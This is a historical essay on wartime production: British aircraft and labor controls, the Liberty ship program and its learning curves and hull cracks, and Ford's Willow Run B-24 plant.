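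As more departments demanded top ratings, British officials ran into the problem that later caused the American priority system to fail. They gradually went back to allotting each department a fixed quantity of scarce materials. By the end of 1941 they were allotting most of the important materials this way, about a year before the United States announced its Controlled Materials Plan.

### Output from 1938 to 1944

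British factories built almost twice as many aircraft in 1940 as in 1939. Growth in the number of aircraft slowed after that. The weight figures below and the quarterly figures averaged in the last column come from Harrison (1989), *A Volume Index of the Total Munitions Output of the United Kingdom*. The first two counts are round numbers.

| Year | Aircraft built | Airframe weight (million lb) | Output adjusted for labor (January 1942 = 100) |
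|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2,800 | 10 | 9 |
| 1939 | 8,000 | 29 | 28 |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 59 | 55 |
| 1941 | 20,094 | 87 | 80 |
| 1942 | 23,670 | 133 | 118 |
| 1943 | 26,260 | 185 | 159 |
| 1944 | 26,460 | 209 | 177 |

The number of aircraft built rose by three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, but the average airframe doubled in weight as factories switched to four-engined bombers, so the count understates the growth in output. Total weight overstates it, because heavier aircraft took fewer hours per pound to build. A Stirling bomber weighed eleven times as much as a Spitfire but took only about five times as many hours. The last column adjusts for this and shows output a little more than tripling. Production peaked in the first quarter of 1944 at an average of 2,473 aircraft a month, about eight years after the first shadow scheme and nearly six years after the expansion of 1938.

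Production fell well short of the plans. In October 1940 Patrick Hennessy, a Ford manager advising Beaverbrook, drew up a program that called for 2,565 aircraft a month by June 1941. Factories averaged about 1,620 a month in the second quarter of 1941, and they never reached Hennessy's figure in any quarter of the war. He had assumed that firms would run several shifts and have a balanced supply of parts and workers. Beaverbrook also liked to set targets out of reach because he believed firms would try harder. These targets led firms to stockpile parts for aircraft they would never build, which made shortages worse. In January 1943 the ministry finally issued a program based on what each firm had managed to produce. It cut that year's planned total from 32,399 to 28,147, which was still too high.

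Bombing had made the targets even less realistic. After the raids of 1940, Beaverbrook spread production among many smaller sites, which held 23 percent of airframe floor space by December 1941. Dispersal protected the industry from later raids, but it cost £11 million, as much as the Air Ministry had approved for shadow factories from March 1936 to December 1938. It also required more people. At Vickers' Weybridge works, the workforce grew 67 percent between 1940 and 1943, but the number of people working directly on production grew only 35 percent.

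Machine tools were another obstacle in 1941. Ritchie reports that in June the ministry was waiting for 13,000 of them, while another 12,000 were installed but idle because they lacked equipment. Postan thinks the general shortage had eased by then. They can both be right, since a factory with plenty of lathes can still stop if it lacks one special grinder. By early 1942 ministry experts believed the industry had roughly as much floor space and machinery as it would need. Few assembly plants worked more than one shift, so a good part of that capacity went unused for much of the day.

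### Controls on workers

Britain still had some spare labor in 1940. Nearly half a million men were out of work from July to November, many of them in towns without war factories. By June 1941 only 158,000 men were unemployed. Skilled workers ran short sooner, and firms took them from one another. In the second half of 1940 the Cammell Laird shipyard lost 140 skilled men, most of them electricians, to aircraft and engineering firms.

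Ernest Bevin, a former union leader whom Churchill had made minister of labor, had the legal power to send people to any job. He used it reluctantly because he expected harsh treatment to provoke strikes. An order of June 1940 required engineering and building firms to hire through government employment exchanges. It stopped them from luring workers with advertisements, but workers could still quit. In some weeks, one factory making magnetos, which supply an engine's ignition spark, reportedly lost two workers for every three it hired.

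Under the Essential Work Order of March 5, 1941, a worker at a covered workplace needed a government official's permission to leave, and the employer could not dismiss anyone without giving the employment exchange a week's notice. The ministry would not apply the order where conditions were unsatisfactory, so a firm that wanted to keep its workers had a reason to improve its canteen or its wages. In the First World War, workers had needed a leaving certificate from their employer, a system they hated. Giving the decision to an official removed one cause of that resentment.

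Keeping workers in place was easier than moving them. In October 1940 a 47-hour week paid £5 10s. 9d. at the aircraft maker de Havilland, near London, but only £4 2s. 6d. at an engine plant in the northwest, where new factories badly needed toolmakers. Bevin's ministry declined to force unemployed London electricians to take lower-paid work in the shipyards of Tyneside. The engineering employers did not agree until June 1941 to make up the difference in basic pay for workers who transferred.

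The largest reserve of labor was women without jobs or in less essential ones. In December 1940 an inquiry under the economist William Beveridge estimated that munitions factories would need more than a million additional women by August 1941, and that another 750,000 would have to replace men in other work. From March 1941 the government required women to register, one age group at a time. Officials moved cautiously because they feared angering the public, and between mid-April and November fewer than 200,000 women transferred to war work or vital civilian industries.

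Parliament went further in December 1941 and made unmarried women aged 20 to 30 liable for conscription. They could choose between the women's services, civil defense and certain industrial jobs. From early 1942, women in that age range could take a new job only through an employment exchange. By August 1943, women made up 35 percent of employees in engineering and related industries and 52 percent in chemicals and explosives, according to an official statement reported in Wanganui Chronicle's *Highly Organised* (1943). According to the same statement, 22.3 million of the 33.1 million people aged 14 to 64 were working full-time "for the war effort". That total seems to include the armed forces and nearly every full-time job, since war industry and the forces together made up only about 45 percent of the working population.

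### Dividing people between the forces and the factories

These controls could move people but not increase their number. From 1942 the government drew up manpower budgets about every six months. Officials estimated how many people would become available, added up what the armed forces, munitions ministries and civilian industries wanted, and cut the demands to fit. The War Cabinet made the final division, as Churchill told Parliament in July 1943 (Hansard, 1943). Britain thus had a body that could settle disputes over workers well before Roosevelt gave James Byrnes similar authority over American agencies.

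The aircraft industry did well in these contests. In December 1942 the Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted 603,000 more workers for the eighteen months ending in December 1943, and the RAF wanted 472,000 more people. The War Cabinet allocated them about 503,000 and 247,000, which together matched what it gave the Navy, the shipyards, the Army and the Army's suppliers combined. In mid-1943 the War Cabinet had to cut the aircraft factories' allocation by about half, to 259,000, but it also gave them first claim on workers. The factories took in 307,000 by the end of the year, exceeding their allocation for the first time, and their workforce peaked at 1.82 million at the start of 1944.

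Officials disagreed at the time about whether a shortage of labor was what held back aircraft production. The Ministry of Labour said that once workers began to arrive, firms often asked it to stop sending them. The aircraft ministry's controller admitted in February 1942 that a lack of unskilled workers explained few of the missed targets. One of the ministry's chief statisticians argued in 1943 that more labor and machines would not automatically produce more aircraft, because a large organization was limited by how well its parts worked together. Yet output picked up early in 1944, several months after the intake of workers had improved. Management mattered too. Ford, English Electric and A.V. Roe, which had either mass-production experience or unusually good production managers, kept growing while other firms stalled.

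Growth in war production as a whole slowed early. Harrison estimates that British munitions output quadrupled between the last quarter of 1939 and the first quarter of 1942, and peaked in the first quarter of 1944 at 6.5 times the 1939 rate. Most of that growth came before the middle of 1942, and output rose only 22 percent in the seven quarters from then until the peak. During most of 1942, British munitions output was already within 15 to 18 percent of its peak, while American and German output was still almost half below its peak in each country. Britain's total economic output, including civilian goods, peaked in 1943 at 27 percent above its prewar level.

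After that, Britain could usually build more of one weapon only by building less of another. British yards built 1.3 million gross tons of merchant ships in 1942. The War Cabinet then shifted workers and berths to escort vessels and later to landing craft, and merchant output fell to about 1 million tons in 1944. Britain could accept this drop because American yards, where it had first ordered cargo ships in 1940, were by then building far more than its own.

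## Liberty ships

Britain turned to American yards because German submarines, mines and aircraft were sinking its merchant ships faster than its own yards could replace them. In October 1940 a mission of shipbuilders and officials arrived in New York to buy sixty simple freighters, each able to carry about 10,000 tons. *The British Merchant Shipping Mission in the United States* (Johnman and Murphy, 2002) reports that the large American yards were already full of rearmament work. The mission's only hope of getting ships in quantity was Todd Shipyards, a firm known mainly for repairs. Todd's partners were construction companies led by Henry Kaiser, who had worked on the Hoover and Grand Coulee dams and knew little about ships. Todd and its partners would have to build two new yards before they could start on the freighters.

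The War Cabinet approved the purchase on November 6, although the price of £25 million was £5 million above its secret limit. The two sides signed contracts on December 20 for yards at Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine. Britain paid for both the yards, estimated at $8.5 million, and the ships, estimated at $87.5 million. Todd had promised the first ship within 12 months and all sixty within 20 to 24 months.

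The sixty-ship program kept to its schedule. *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf 1990) reports that the Richmond yard laid the keel of the first ship, the *Ocean Vanguard*, in April 1941 and delivered it on October 27, ten months after the contract. The South Portland yard delivered the last ship in November 1942, 23 months after the contract.

### The American program

The U.S. Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered merchant ships, did not at first want any of these freighters for itself. Its chairman, Admiral Emory Land, remembered the surplus of ships after the First World War. In November 1940 he warned that building more new yards would be wasteful and that anyone hoping for quick deliveries would be greatly disappointed. He preferred the Commission's own standard cargo ships, which were faster and would be useful for twenty years. Yet the estimates he sent to the White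 House that month showed how much sooner the simple ship would be ready. (A way is the berth on which workers assemble a hull before launching it.)

| | Simple British type | Commission's standard types |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 knots | 15 to 16 knots |
| First delivery | 11 months | 15 months |
| Output after that | 100 a year from 27 ways | 50 a year from 25 ways |
| Cost per ship | $1.4–1.6 million | $2.25–2.5 million |

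The standard ships would also have competed with the Navy for machinery, especially turbines and their precisely cut gears. The British type used a nearly obsolete steam piston engine, but firms that had never made marine engines could build it.

President Roosevelt overruled Land and, on December 28, 1940, authorized new yards for 200 emergency ships, later known as Liberty ships. Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice chairman, chose the British hull over one by his own designers that had fewer curved plates and would have been easier to build. He did so because the British type was proven at sea and the naval architects Gibbs & Cox were already redrawing the plans for American yards. British firms left many details to experienced craftsmen, so the 80 working drawings for the engine grew to about 550.

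The 200 ships made up the first of five expansions, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Emergency Shipbuilding Program*. That first expansion included seven more new yards with 51 shipways, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2021). The Commission added 112 ships in April 1941, placed large orders after Pearl Harbor, and ordered more in June 1942, after submarines had sunk many ships off the American coast. By the end of the war, American yards had built 2,710 Liberty ships, including 2,580 standard cargo ships.

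Bourneuf's monthly figures, which leave out tankers and coal carriers, show how deliveries grew.

| Month | Yards delivering | Liberties delivered | Average days to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 2 | 2 | 236 |
| June 1942 | 9 | 51 | 122 |
| December 1942 | 12 | 82 | 55 |
| May 1943 | 15 | 120 | 58 |
| December 1943 | 12 | 118 | 42 |
| December 1944 | 8 | 44 | 49 |

Roosevelt committed to the program on December 28, 1940, when he authorized the yards, though Congress did not fund the ships until February 6, 1941. The first Liberty ship was completed on December 30, 1941, twelve months after the commitment, and output peaked in May 1943, 29 months after it. Output later declined in good part because the government needed fewer new cargo ships. Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943 and moved the rest to less dangerous waters, so the Allies had fewer losses to replace. Several yards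 also switched to tankers, naval vessels or the faster Victory cargo ship.

### Building ships in sections

A yard's output depends mainly on how many slipways it has and how long each hull occupies one. A yard with 12 slipways can launch three ships a month if each hull occupies a slipway for 120 days, and twelve a month if each takes 30 days.

The new yards shortened the time each hull spent on the building way by doing most of the work elsewhere. Steel plate came in on the inland side, and workers in a large assembly area welded it into sections such as bulkheads, deckhouses and parts of the double bottom. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. After the launch, other crews finished the ship at a dock while the yard laid a new keel on the empty way, usually within a day.

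Welding suited building ships from prefabricated sections. Shipbuilders in the First World War had joined plates with hundreds of thousands of rivets, and their cranes could lift sections of only a few tons, so much of the work had to be done in the cramped hull. In an open assembly area, a crane could turn a section over so that the welder always worked downward on a flat surface, which is much easier than welding overhead. Flat, straight joints also suited semiautomatic welding machines.

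Because the work was easier, the yards could hire people who had never built a ship. Clay Bedford, who ran the Richmond yards for Kaiser, recalled that perhaps 18 to 20 of his 96,000 workers were experienced shipfitters (quoted in Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*). Managers divided the work into tasks that a beginner could learn in months. The Maritime Commission helped by buying standard parts from about 500 factories and sending them to whichever yard needed them.

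American yards, however, used more labor per ship than British ones. A British yard needed about 336,000 hours of direct labor to build a ship of this type. The first American and Canadian ships took about 600,000 hours, and Richmond eventually got down to 375,000. Sir Amos Ayre, Britain's director of merchant shipbuilding, calculated in 1942 that Richmond produced 28 tons of shipping per worker a year, against 57 tons in a yard on the River Wear. Ayre was defending his industry against American criticism, but the labor hours support him. The American method used more workers to save time on the slipways, which made sense because the United States still had workers to hire.

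Britain had neither the people nor the space to copy it. Ayre toured the American yards in September 1942 and thought Kaiser's yard at Vancouver, Washington, was probably the finest in the world. But it covered nearly a square mile, and he doubted Britain could find a site that large. British shipyards employed 170,000 people that spring, and only a fifth of them were building merchant ships.

### Starting before the yards were ready

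Every Liberty yard began building ships before the yard was finished. A yard could lay a keel as soon as it had a usable shipway, and the Commission saw no reason to wait for the remaining cranes and workshops. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) gives the example of a second yard at South Portland, which laid its first Liberty keel in September 1941. In early January 1942 the yard had four ships under construction, but it had received five of its seven planned cranes and only three of them worked. It was building two of the ships largely by hand welding. Vickery told Congress that a new yard needed about a year to "get really producing".

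Thompson's main evidence comes from the California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, in Los Angeles. Construction of the yard began on January 10, 1941, and Calship laid its first keel on May 24. It delivered that ship the following February, after 273 days and 1.735 million hours of labor. The *Finley Peter Dunne*, delivered in June 1943, took 31 days and 406,000 hours, both yard records for a Liberty ship.

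Some of the improvement came suddenly. Calship laid its twentieth keel on January 14, 1942, and took 157 days to deliver the ship. It laid the next keel two weeks later and delivered that ship in 119 days, about three weeks before the twentieth. Workers could hardly have learned that much in two weeks. Thompson infers that some building ways had lacked proper access to the prefabrication area until then.

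The overlap made the first ships slow and expensive to build, but it probably got them delivered sooner. Calship delivered its first ship on February 27, 1942. If it had waited a full year to lay a keel and then built the ship in 119 days, the time its twenty-first ship took, the first delivery would have come in May.

### The learning curve at Calship

Hours per ship fell sharply at all four of the largest yards. These are Thompson's figures for total labor and building time.

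| Yard | Hours, first ship | Hours, last ship | Hours, record | Days, first ship | Days, last ship | Days, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 406,000 | 273 | 48 | 31 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 302,000 | 159 | 27 | 7 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 412,000 | 244 | 40 | 28 |
| Oregon, Portland | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 294,000 | 253 | 25 | 20 |

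Richmond's seven-day record was a publicity stunt. In November 1942 the yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* four days and fifteen hours after laying the keel, and sent it on sea trials three days later. Before laying the keel, workers had combined roughly 250,000 parts into 97 large pieces and done 152,000 feet of the welding, leaving only 57,800 feet for the slipway. They then lifted a piece into place every 69 minutes. The yard's next-fastest ship took 25 days. Kaiser's Oregon yard had started the contest between yards in September by launching a ship in ten days.

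*Invention & Technology* argues that the record was also useful, because the *Peary* took thousands fewer hours of labor than earlier ships and the average time on the shipway then fell by almost a quarter. That may be true of Richmond, but across the whole program the average building time rose from 56 days in November 1942 to 62 days the following February, when three more yards were delivering ships.

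Calship's ordinary production gives a better measure of progress. It built 336 Liberties, including 30 tankers. In Wright's learning-curve formula, where b sets how steeply the hours fall, the first and last ships give

475,000 = 1,735,000 × 336^(−b)

so b = ln(1,735,000 ÷ 475,000) ÷ ln(336) = 1.296 ÷ 5.817, or about 0.223. Each doubling of the total multiplies hours by 2^(−0.223), which is 0.857. Hours per ship therefore fell by about 14 percent with each doubling. On this curve the second ship would take about 1.49 million hours and the hundredth about 622,000.

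Calship's figure is near the bottom of the range that Allen Searle published in 1945. He studied the Liberty yards individually and found that each doubling of the number of ships built cut hours per ship by 12 to 24 percent. Calship's figure is low partly because its last ship took 17 percent more labor than its record ship, the *Finley Peter Dunne*, had taken ten months earlier. The *Dunne* was probably around the yard's 190th Liberty keel, and a curve drawn from the first ship to the *Dunne* gives a fall of about 17 percent per doubling.

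In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from that of other inputs. He assumed that a yard's output in a month depended on four things:

output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here A is a constant, t is time, W is the number of ways, L is hours of labor and Y is everything the yard had built before that month. The exponent γ measures the effect of experience. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, so a yard with twice the experience produced about 17 percent more from the same ways and labor. Time by itself made no significant difference. The result became famous among economists, and Robert Lucas called it the best evidence he knew about learning on the job.

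### Experience or equipment

Rapping's test depends on W, a yard's number of ways, being a good measure of its equipment. That number hardly changed during the war, so the equation treats a yard's equipment as nearly fixed. Thompson found the spending records and showed that it was not.

The Maritime Commission authorized $4.8 million for Calship in January 1941 and $4.3 million in April, enough for fourteen ways and their supporting facilities. It later approved another $17.6 million:

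| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941–January 1943, in several steps | $8.2 million | Various additions |
| January 1942 | $2.8 million | Prefabrication buildings, electrical and automatic welding equipment |
| June 1942 | $1.9 million | Larger cranes, more welding equipment |
| April 1943 | $4.7 million | Conversion to Victory ships |

Authorized investment roughly tripled, to $26.7 million. Naval Marine Archive's *California Shipbuilding (CalShip) (Kaiser), Los Angeles CA* gives a similar figure of $27 million. Excluding the money for Victory ships, investment was still 2.4 times the original amount. Larger cranes gave each worker more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, and allowed larger sections.

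The new equipment arrived as the number of completed ships was rising, so their effects are hard to separate. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.91. When Thompson applied Rapping's equation to Calship, the exponent on experience was 0.30. When he replaced experience with cumulative investment, the exponent was 0.34. Rapping's estimate of the gains from experience could easily include gains that came from cranes and other new equipment.

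The investment may itself have been a result of learning, because managers found out from experience what they needed. Vickery told Congress that yards often asked for more equipment as people thought of new things they wanted. Thompson argues that the main additions followed new orders. On January 16, 1942, Calship received a contract for 109 more ships and approval for $2.8 million of equipment. On June 16, it received a contract for 60 more ships and approval for another $1.9 million. The orders explain the timing of the investment, but managers may still have chosen better equipment because they had already built some ships.

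Differences among the yards also support Thompson. The four yards with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per way, compared with 27 at the three less productive yards, and about 60 percent more prefabrication space per way. Machinery spending was less closely related to productivity, since Bethlehem-Fairfield had the highest spending per way of the seven yards but below-average productivity.

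Thompson's 1997 draft attributes a 45 percent cut in hours per ship over Calship's first twenty ships to the completion of the yard. It attributes most of the remaining reduction to investment, and on average only about 5 percent of the total reduction is unexplained. Thompson concludes that this leaves no room for learning.

That conclusion is too strong. The draft assumes that all the savings on the first twenty ships came from completing the yard, so it rules out learning when a learning curve is steepest. For later ships, Thompson had only rough estimates of the equipment in use. To reduce the effect of errors in them, he relied on the changes in equipment that he could predict from the date and the number of ships already built. This standard statistical method works here only if experience had no direct effect on labor hours, which is the point in dispute. The result also looks implausible,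 because it implies that doubling Calship's equipment, with the same total employment, would have cut the labor needed for each ship by two-thirds. Some of the savings attributed to equipment probably came from what workers and managers learned.

In his 2001 article, Thompson still argued that earlier studies had overstated learning because they missed the investment, but he now accepted that some of the learning was real. The 14 percent fall per doubling at Calship is therefore best understood as the combined effect of practice, new equipment and a finished yard. A buyer who ordered 336 ships but paid for no further cranes or workshops would probably have seen a smaller fall.

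Earlier studies found that yards lost considerable skill as workers left or production slowed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used fuller records to account for changes in the types of ship being built, and found that the rate of skill loss was much lower and might be zero. The higher hours on Calship's last Liberties are thus weak evidence of lost skill, since the yard had built tankers in the meantime and was changing over to Victory ships.

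### Cracked hulls

On January 16, 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water at a shipyard in Portland, Oregon. It was one day old, and people heard the crack a mile away. (Thompson calls it a Liberty, but no yard launched a Liberty tanker until that July.) Eight standard Liberties had already suffered dangerous fractures, but the *Schenectady* broke in full view of a city, and the newspapers reported it.

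By June 1946, 103 Liberties had suffered at least one fracture serious enough to endanger or sink the ship. Another 291 had less serious cracks that could have spread. Together these ships made up about 15 percent of the fleet. An official investigation of 2,993 welded merchant ships, most of them Liberties, found that only five had broken completely in two.

Investigators blamed the fractures on several causes. The steel became brittle in the cold, and stress concentrated at the square corners of the cargo hatches, where about half of the serious fractures began. A crack in a welded ship can also run from one plate into the next, whereas in a riveted ship it tends to stop at the plate's edge. Bad welding and heavy loads in rough seas also contributed.

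The pressure for speed contributed to the bad welding. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than full durability. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work. In Baltimore, prosecutors accused nine welders of filling joints with loose pieces of metal and welding over them, which was quick but left the joints weak. At Calship, some poorly skilled welders passed their qualifying tests by submitting samples made by other people.

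Thompson tested the connection between speed and cracking on Calship's 306 standard Liberties, 63 of which developed fractures. Ships that took fewer hours to build were more likely to crack, even after he allowed for their time in service and date of construction. For keels laid before May 1943, a fall in direct labor from 1.25 million to 350,000 hours raised the estimated chance of a fracture from almost zero to nearly a third. Automatic welding, as well as careless work, may explain this, because Calship used more of it on the quickest ships and it could itself produce weaker joints.

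Between February and April 1943 the Maritime Commission ordered design changes for new ships. Shipbuilders rounded and strengthened the hatch corners and added riveted seams to stop cracks from spreading. At Calship, the estimated chance of a fracture in a ship built with 350,000 hours of direct labor fell from about a third to a tenth. The yard could therefore build much safer ships while keeping most of its speed.

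Thompson also estimated the losses from the cracks. He assumed that a serious fracture took 150,000 hours of labor to repair and kept the ship out of service for two months, and that a lesser one took 50,000 hours and one month. At the earlier risk of one in three, the loss is about 33,000 hours per ship, or 8 percent of the labor in the *Finley Peter Dunne*. This is small compared with the savings of more than a million hours since the yard's first ship, but the estimate doesn't account for the lives of the crews.

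## Willow Run and the American aircraft plants

Ford Motor Company took on a much harder product than the Liberty ship. It set out to build the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber with more than 300,000 rivets, with its car-making methods at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. The federal government paid for the plant. Ford fell far behind schedule for more than a year, then completed about one bomber per working hour in the spring of 1944.

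### The plan and the first bomber

Henry Ford was a reluctant supplier. He had said he would not make weapons for other countries, and in June 1940 he backed out of an agreement to build 6,000 Merlin aircraft engines, as Majerczyk recounts in *Overcoming Fear*. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, supported the bomber project more strongly. Consolidated Aircraft was already building B-24s in San Diego, largely by hand, and Sorensen compared the work to a tailor fitting a suit. He promised to build a plane every hour.

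The government first asked Ford for only 100 bomber kits a month, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. Consolidated would assemble them at a new plant in Fort Worth, and Douglas Aircraft at another in Tulsa. In the spring of 1941, planners raised Willow Run's total to 350 a month, made up of 150 kits and 200 complete bombers, so Ford had to more than double the size of the plant.

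The Army Air Corps issued its letters of intent on February 21, 1941, and Ford broke ground at Willow Run on April 18, according to the chronology in Sarah Jo Peterson's *Planning the Home Front* (2013). Parts of the factory began production that September.

Accounts differ on when Willow Run finished its first bomber. The aviation writer Swopes says it left the assembly line on May 15, 1942, and Majerczyk also gives May, but Peterson gives September 10. They are probably describing different aircraft, an early one that Ford finished in May and the first from regular production in September. The plant built only 56 bombers in 1942, which averages about 15 a month if regular production began in September, but only seven or eight if it began in May. The higher rate fits better with the 37 it built in January 1943.

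September is therefore the better date for first output, almost 19 months after commitment. Using May would shorten the interval to 15 months. Even the longer interval is about six months shorter than Castle Bromwich took to reach first output of the much smaller Spitfire.

### Monthly output

The figures below for 1942, early 1943 and the peak come from *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history from The Henry Ford. The two averages are calculated from the plant's running totals. Ford completed the 6,000th bomber in early September 1944 and the 8,685th and last on June 28, 1945.

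| Period | B-24s per month |
|---|---|
| September–December 1942 | about 15 |
| January 1943 | 37 |
| February 1943 | 70 |
| March 1943 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 |
| May 1943–early September 1944 | about 340 on average |
| Peak month, spring 1944 | 453 |
| September 1944–June 1945 | about 280 on average |

The final total was 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits. A kit contained 80 percent of a bomber's parts and filled two tractor-trailers, so the running totals overstate the number of aircraft that Ford finished itself. Majerczyk dates Willow Run's thousandth Liberator as late as November 1943, probably because that count excludes kits. If it included them, Ford would have needed to build 500 a month to reach 6,000 by the following September, which is more than it made in its best month.

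Production peaked in April 1944 according to The Henry Ford, or in March according to Peterson, 37 or 38 months after commitment. Workers on two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, built the 453 bombers in 468 hours, or about one per working hour. Counting nonworking hours as well, they built one roughly every hour and a half.

The plant could probably have built bombers faster. Ford was planning for 650 a month when the government cut its B-24 orders because it wanted the longer-range B-29, which other companies built. So the peak production rate partly reflects how many B-24s the Army still wanted to buy.

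### Design changes and fixed tooling

Ford pressed many aluminum parts into shape with hard steel dies. Aircraft makers preferred dies of softer metal, which they thought were gentler on aluminum. Steel dies lasted longer and made more accurate parts, so workers spent less time adjusting parts to fit. But each die made only one shape, so a design change could make it useless.

Suppose a steel die takes 1,000 hours to make and saves two hours on every part, so Ford recovers the time after 500 parts. If the Army changes the part after 200, Ford has recovered only 400 hours, a net loss of 600, and must make another die before the line can restart. A shop that shapes the part by hand doesn't save those two hours per part, but it can adopt the new design almost at once.

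The Army kept changing the B-24, and by 1943 critics were calling Willow Run "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943. Edsel Ford, the company's president and Henry's son, blamed the trouble on design changes, but Truman was unimpressed. Other committee members were more sympathetic. They blamed design changes and a shortage of workers, and said the plant had improved vastly in a year, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943).

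Ford had an obvious interest in blaming the Army. It had also chosen production methods that suited a settled design while combat was still exposing faults in the bomber. Nuffield's managers had faced the same problem at Castle Bromwich. The Americans responded by leaving many of the changes to the modification centers, which kept the assembly lines moving.

The tooling eventually raised output per worker. In February 1943 Willow Run had 37,133 employees and built 70 bombers, or about 530 workers per bomber. In its peak production month it needed fewer than 95 per bomber, even assuming employment was at its wartime high. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because many workers in early 1943 were making parts for later aircraft, and other companies had taken over some of the work by 1944.

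### Turnover and housing

Edsel Ford told the senators in February 1943 that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, 5,000 of them for the armed forces. Employment had grown by nearly 15,000 since June 1942. The company must therefore have hired roughly 25,000 people to gain 15,000, and it had to train all of them.

Edsel Ford's figure implies that about 4 percent of the workforce left each month. Ilzetzki gives 4 percent as the average quit rate in aircraft plants, but also cites the historian Maury Klein for quits as high as 50 percent a month at Willow Run. The plant can't have sustained that rate for long, since it would have lost more people in a single month than Ford reported losing in about eight. Ford may have understated the problem, but even 4 percent a month was serious for a factory that was trying to grow.

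Many workers had nowhere to live. Willow Run was about 27 miles from Detroit, and Edsel Ford had counted on the city to house most of them. Then the government rationed gasoline and tires, which made the daily drive impractical. Workers set up tents and trailers near the plant, often without sewers or clean water. Majerczyk blames these conditions for high absenteeism.

The United Auto Workers (UAW) had proposed a new town in 1941. Peterson's *Chronology* shows how slowly the housing arrived.

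| Date | Housing for Willow Run workers |
|---|---|
| November 1941 | Roosevelt approves a study of the UAW's proposal |
| May 1942 | The National Housing Agency announces a town of 6,000 permanent homes |
| August 1942 | State police evict workers camping near the plant; the WPB cuts the town to 2,500 homes |
| October 1942 | The agency switches to temporary housing at the UAW's request |
| February 1943 | The first dormitories open |
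| August 1943 | The first family apartments open |
| December 1943 | The temporary village reaches its wartime peak of 1,728 families |

Part of the delay was political. Planners considered sites near Wayne and Inkster, which did not object, but Superior Township opposed a third site there. According to Majerczyk, the township's conservatives feared that 40,000 union members would vote as a progressive bloc. They kept the planned town out of the township, and the government put temporary housing closer to the plant.

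Local opposition explains only part of the delay. The WPB had barred nonessential construction in April 1942 to save materials, and that December it limited public war housing nationwide to temporary buildings. By then the UAW, the town's strongest advocate, had given up on permanent homes, presumably to get something built sooner.

The first family apartments opened two months after employment at Willow Run peaked at 42,506. By then the plant had raised its monthly output from 37 bombers to at least 146. The lack of housing made it harder to hire and keep workers in 1942 and early 1943, but Ford got through the worst of its production trouble before most of the housing was built. Roads were also late. Officials dedicated the plant's access roads two days after the September bomber, and opened the expressway to Detroit less than four months before production ended.

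### Moving work to other companies

On April 5, 1943, Ford agreed to move some of its B-24 work to subcontractors. It had originally planned to do nearly everything in one enormous factory, but subcontracting meant that fewer people had to move to Ypsilanti. Employment at Willow Run fell by a third between June 1943 and June 1944, even though output was much higher by then.

The change did not help immediately. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces confronted Ford about its repeated failure to meet schedules. Subcontractors also had to find tools and learn the work, and one late part could hold up the final assembly line.

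Other aircraft makers also moved work to outside plants. At the median plant, the share of labor hours worked in these "feeder" plants rose from 10 to 30 percent after Pearl Harbor. Boeing had run out of people to hire in Seattle and used feeder plants to reach workers elsewhere. According to Ilzetzki, many executives later told Harvard Business School researchers that subcontracting had been more trouble than it was worth. They had to supervise distant plants and pass on every design change, and they rejected many of the parts. Subcontracting seems to have eased the labor shortage but added to managers' work.

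### The 50,000-plane target

Willow Run was one of dozens of plants working toward Roosevelt's target of 50,000 aircraft a year, a goal government economists thought impossible in May 1940. These are rounded counts of American military aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft built |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 |
| 1941 | 19,400 |
| 1942 | 47,800 |
| 1943 | 85,900 |
| 1944 | 96,300 |

Annual aircraft output first passed 50,000 in 1943. Production climbed throughout 1942, so factories must have reached that annual rate in the second half of that year, a little over two years after the speech. Ilzetzki treats the 50,000 as a total for the whole war, but the timing is about the same, since the cumulative count also passed 50,000 in the second half of 1942.

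In 1944 the United States built about 3.6 times as many aircraft as Britain. Between January 1942 and the peak, the number of aircraft built each month rose about 3.5 times, while labor hours and factory floor space each rose about 2.5 times. The rest of the increase came from higher output per hour and per square foot. Measured by weight, the gain was far larger, because the average aircraft became heavier.

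The industry's plants also ran longer hours for a time. Ilzetzki measures this as the labor a plant used, as a share of what it would have used if its busiest shift had worked around the clock. The median plant reached 52 percent at the end of 1942, or about 87 hours a week, compared with about 60 in peacetime. The share then fell while output kept rising, so longer hours cannot explain the growth in 1943.

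### Finding workers without conscription

In April 1942 Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission to manage the supply of civilian workers. It graded local labor markets by how scarce workers were and tried to steer contracts to places with spare workers. It could not order a civilian to take a particular job. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but Congress never passed one. The United States therefore relied on recruitment and pay, while Britain used registration and, for some women, conscription.

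The government froze wages at their March 1942 level but approved many raises. In counties with aircraft plants, wages rose 20 percent between 1942 and 1945. They were generally higher where labor was scarcer, so pay still gave people some reason to move where factories needed them.

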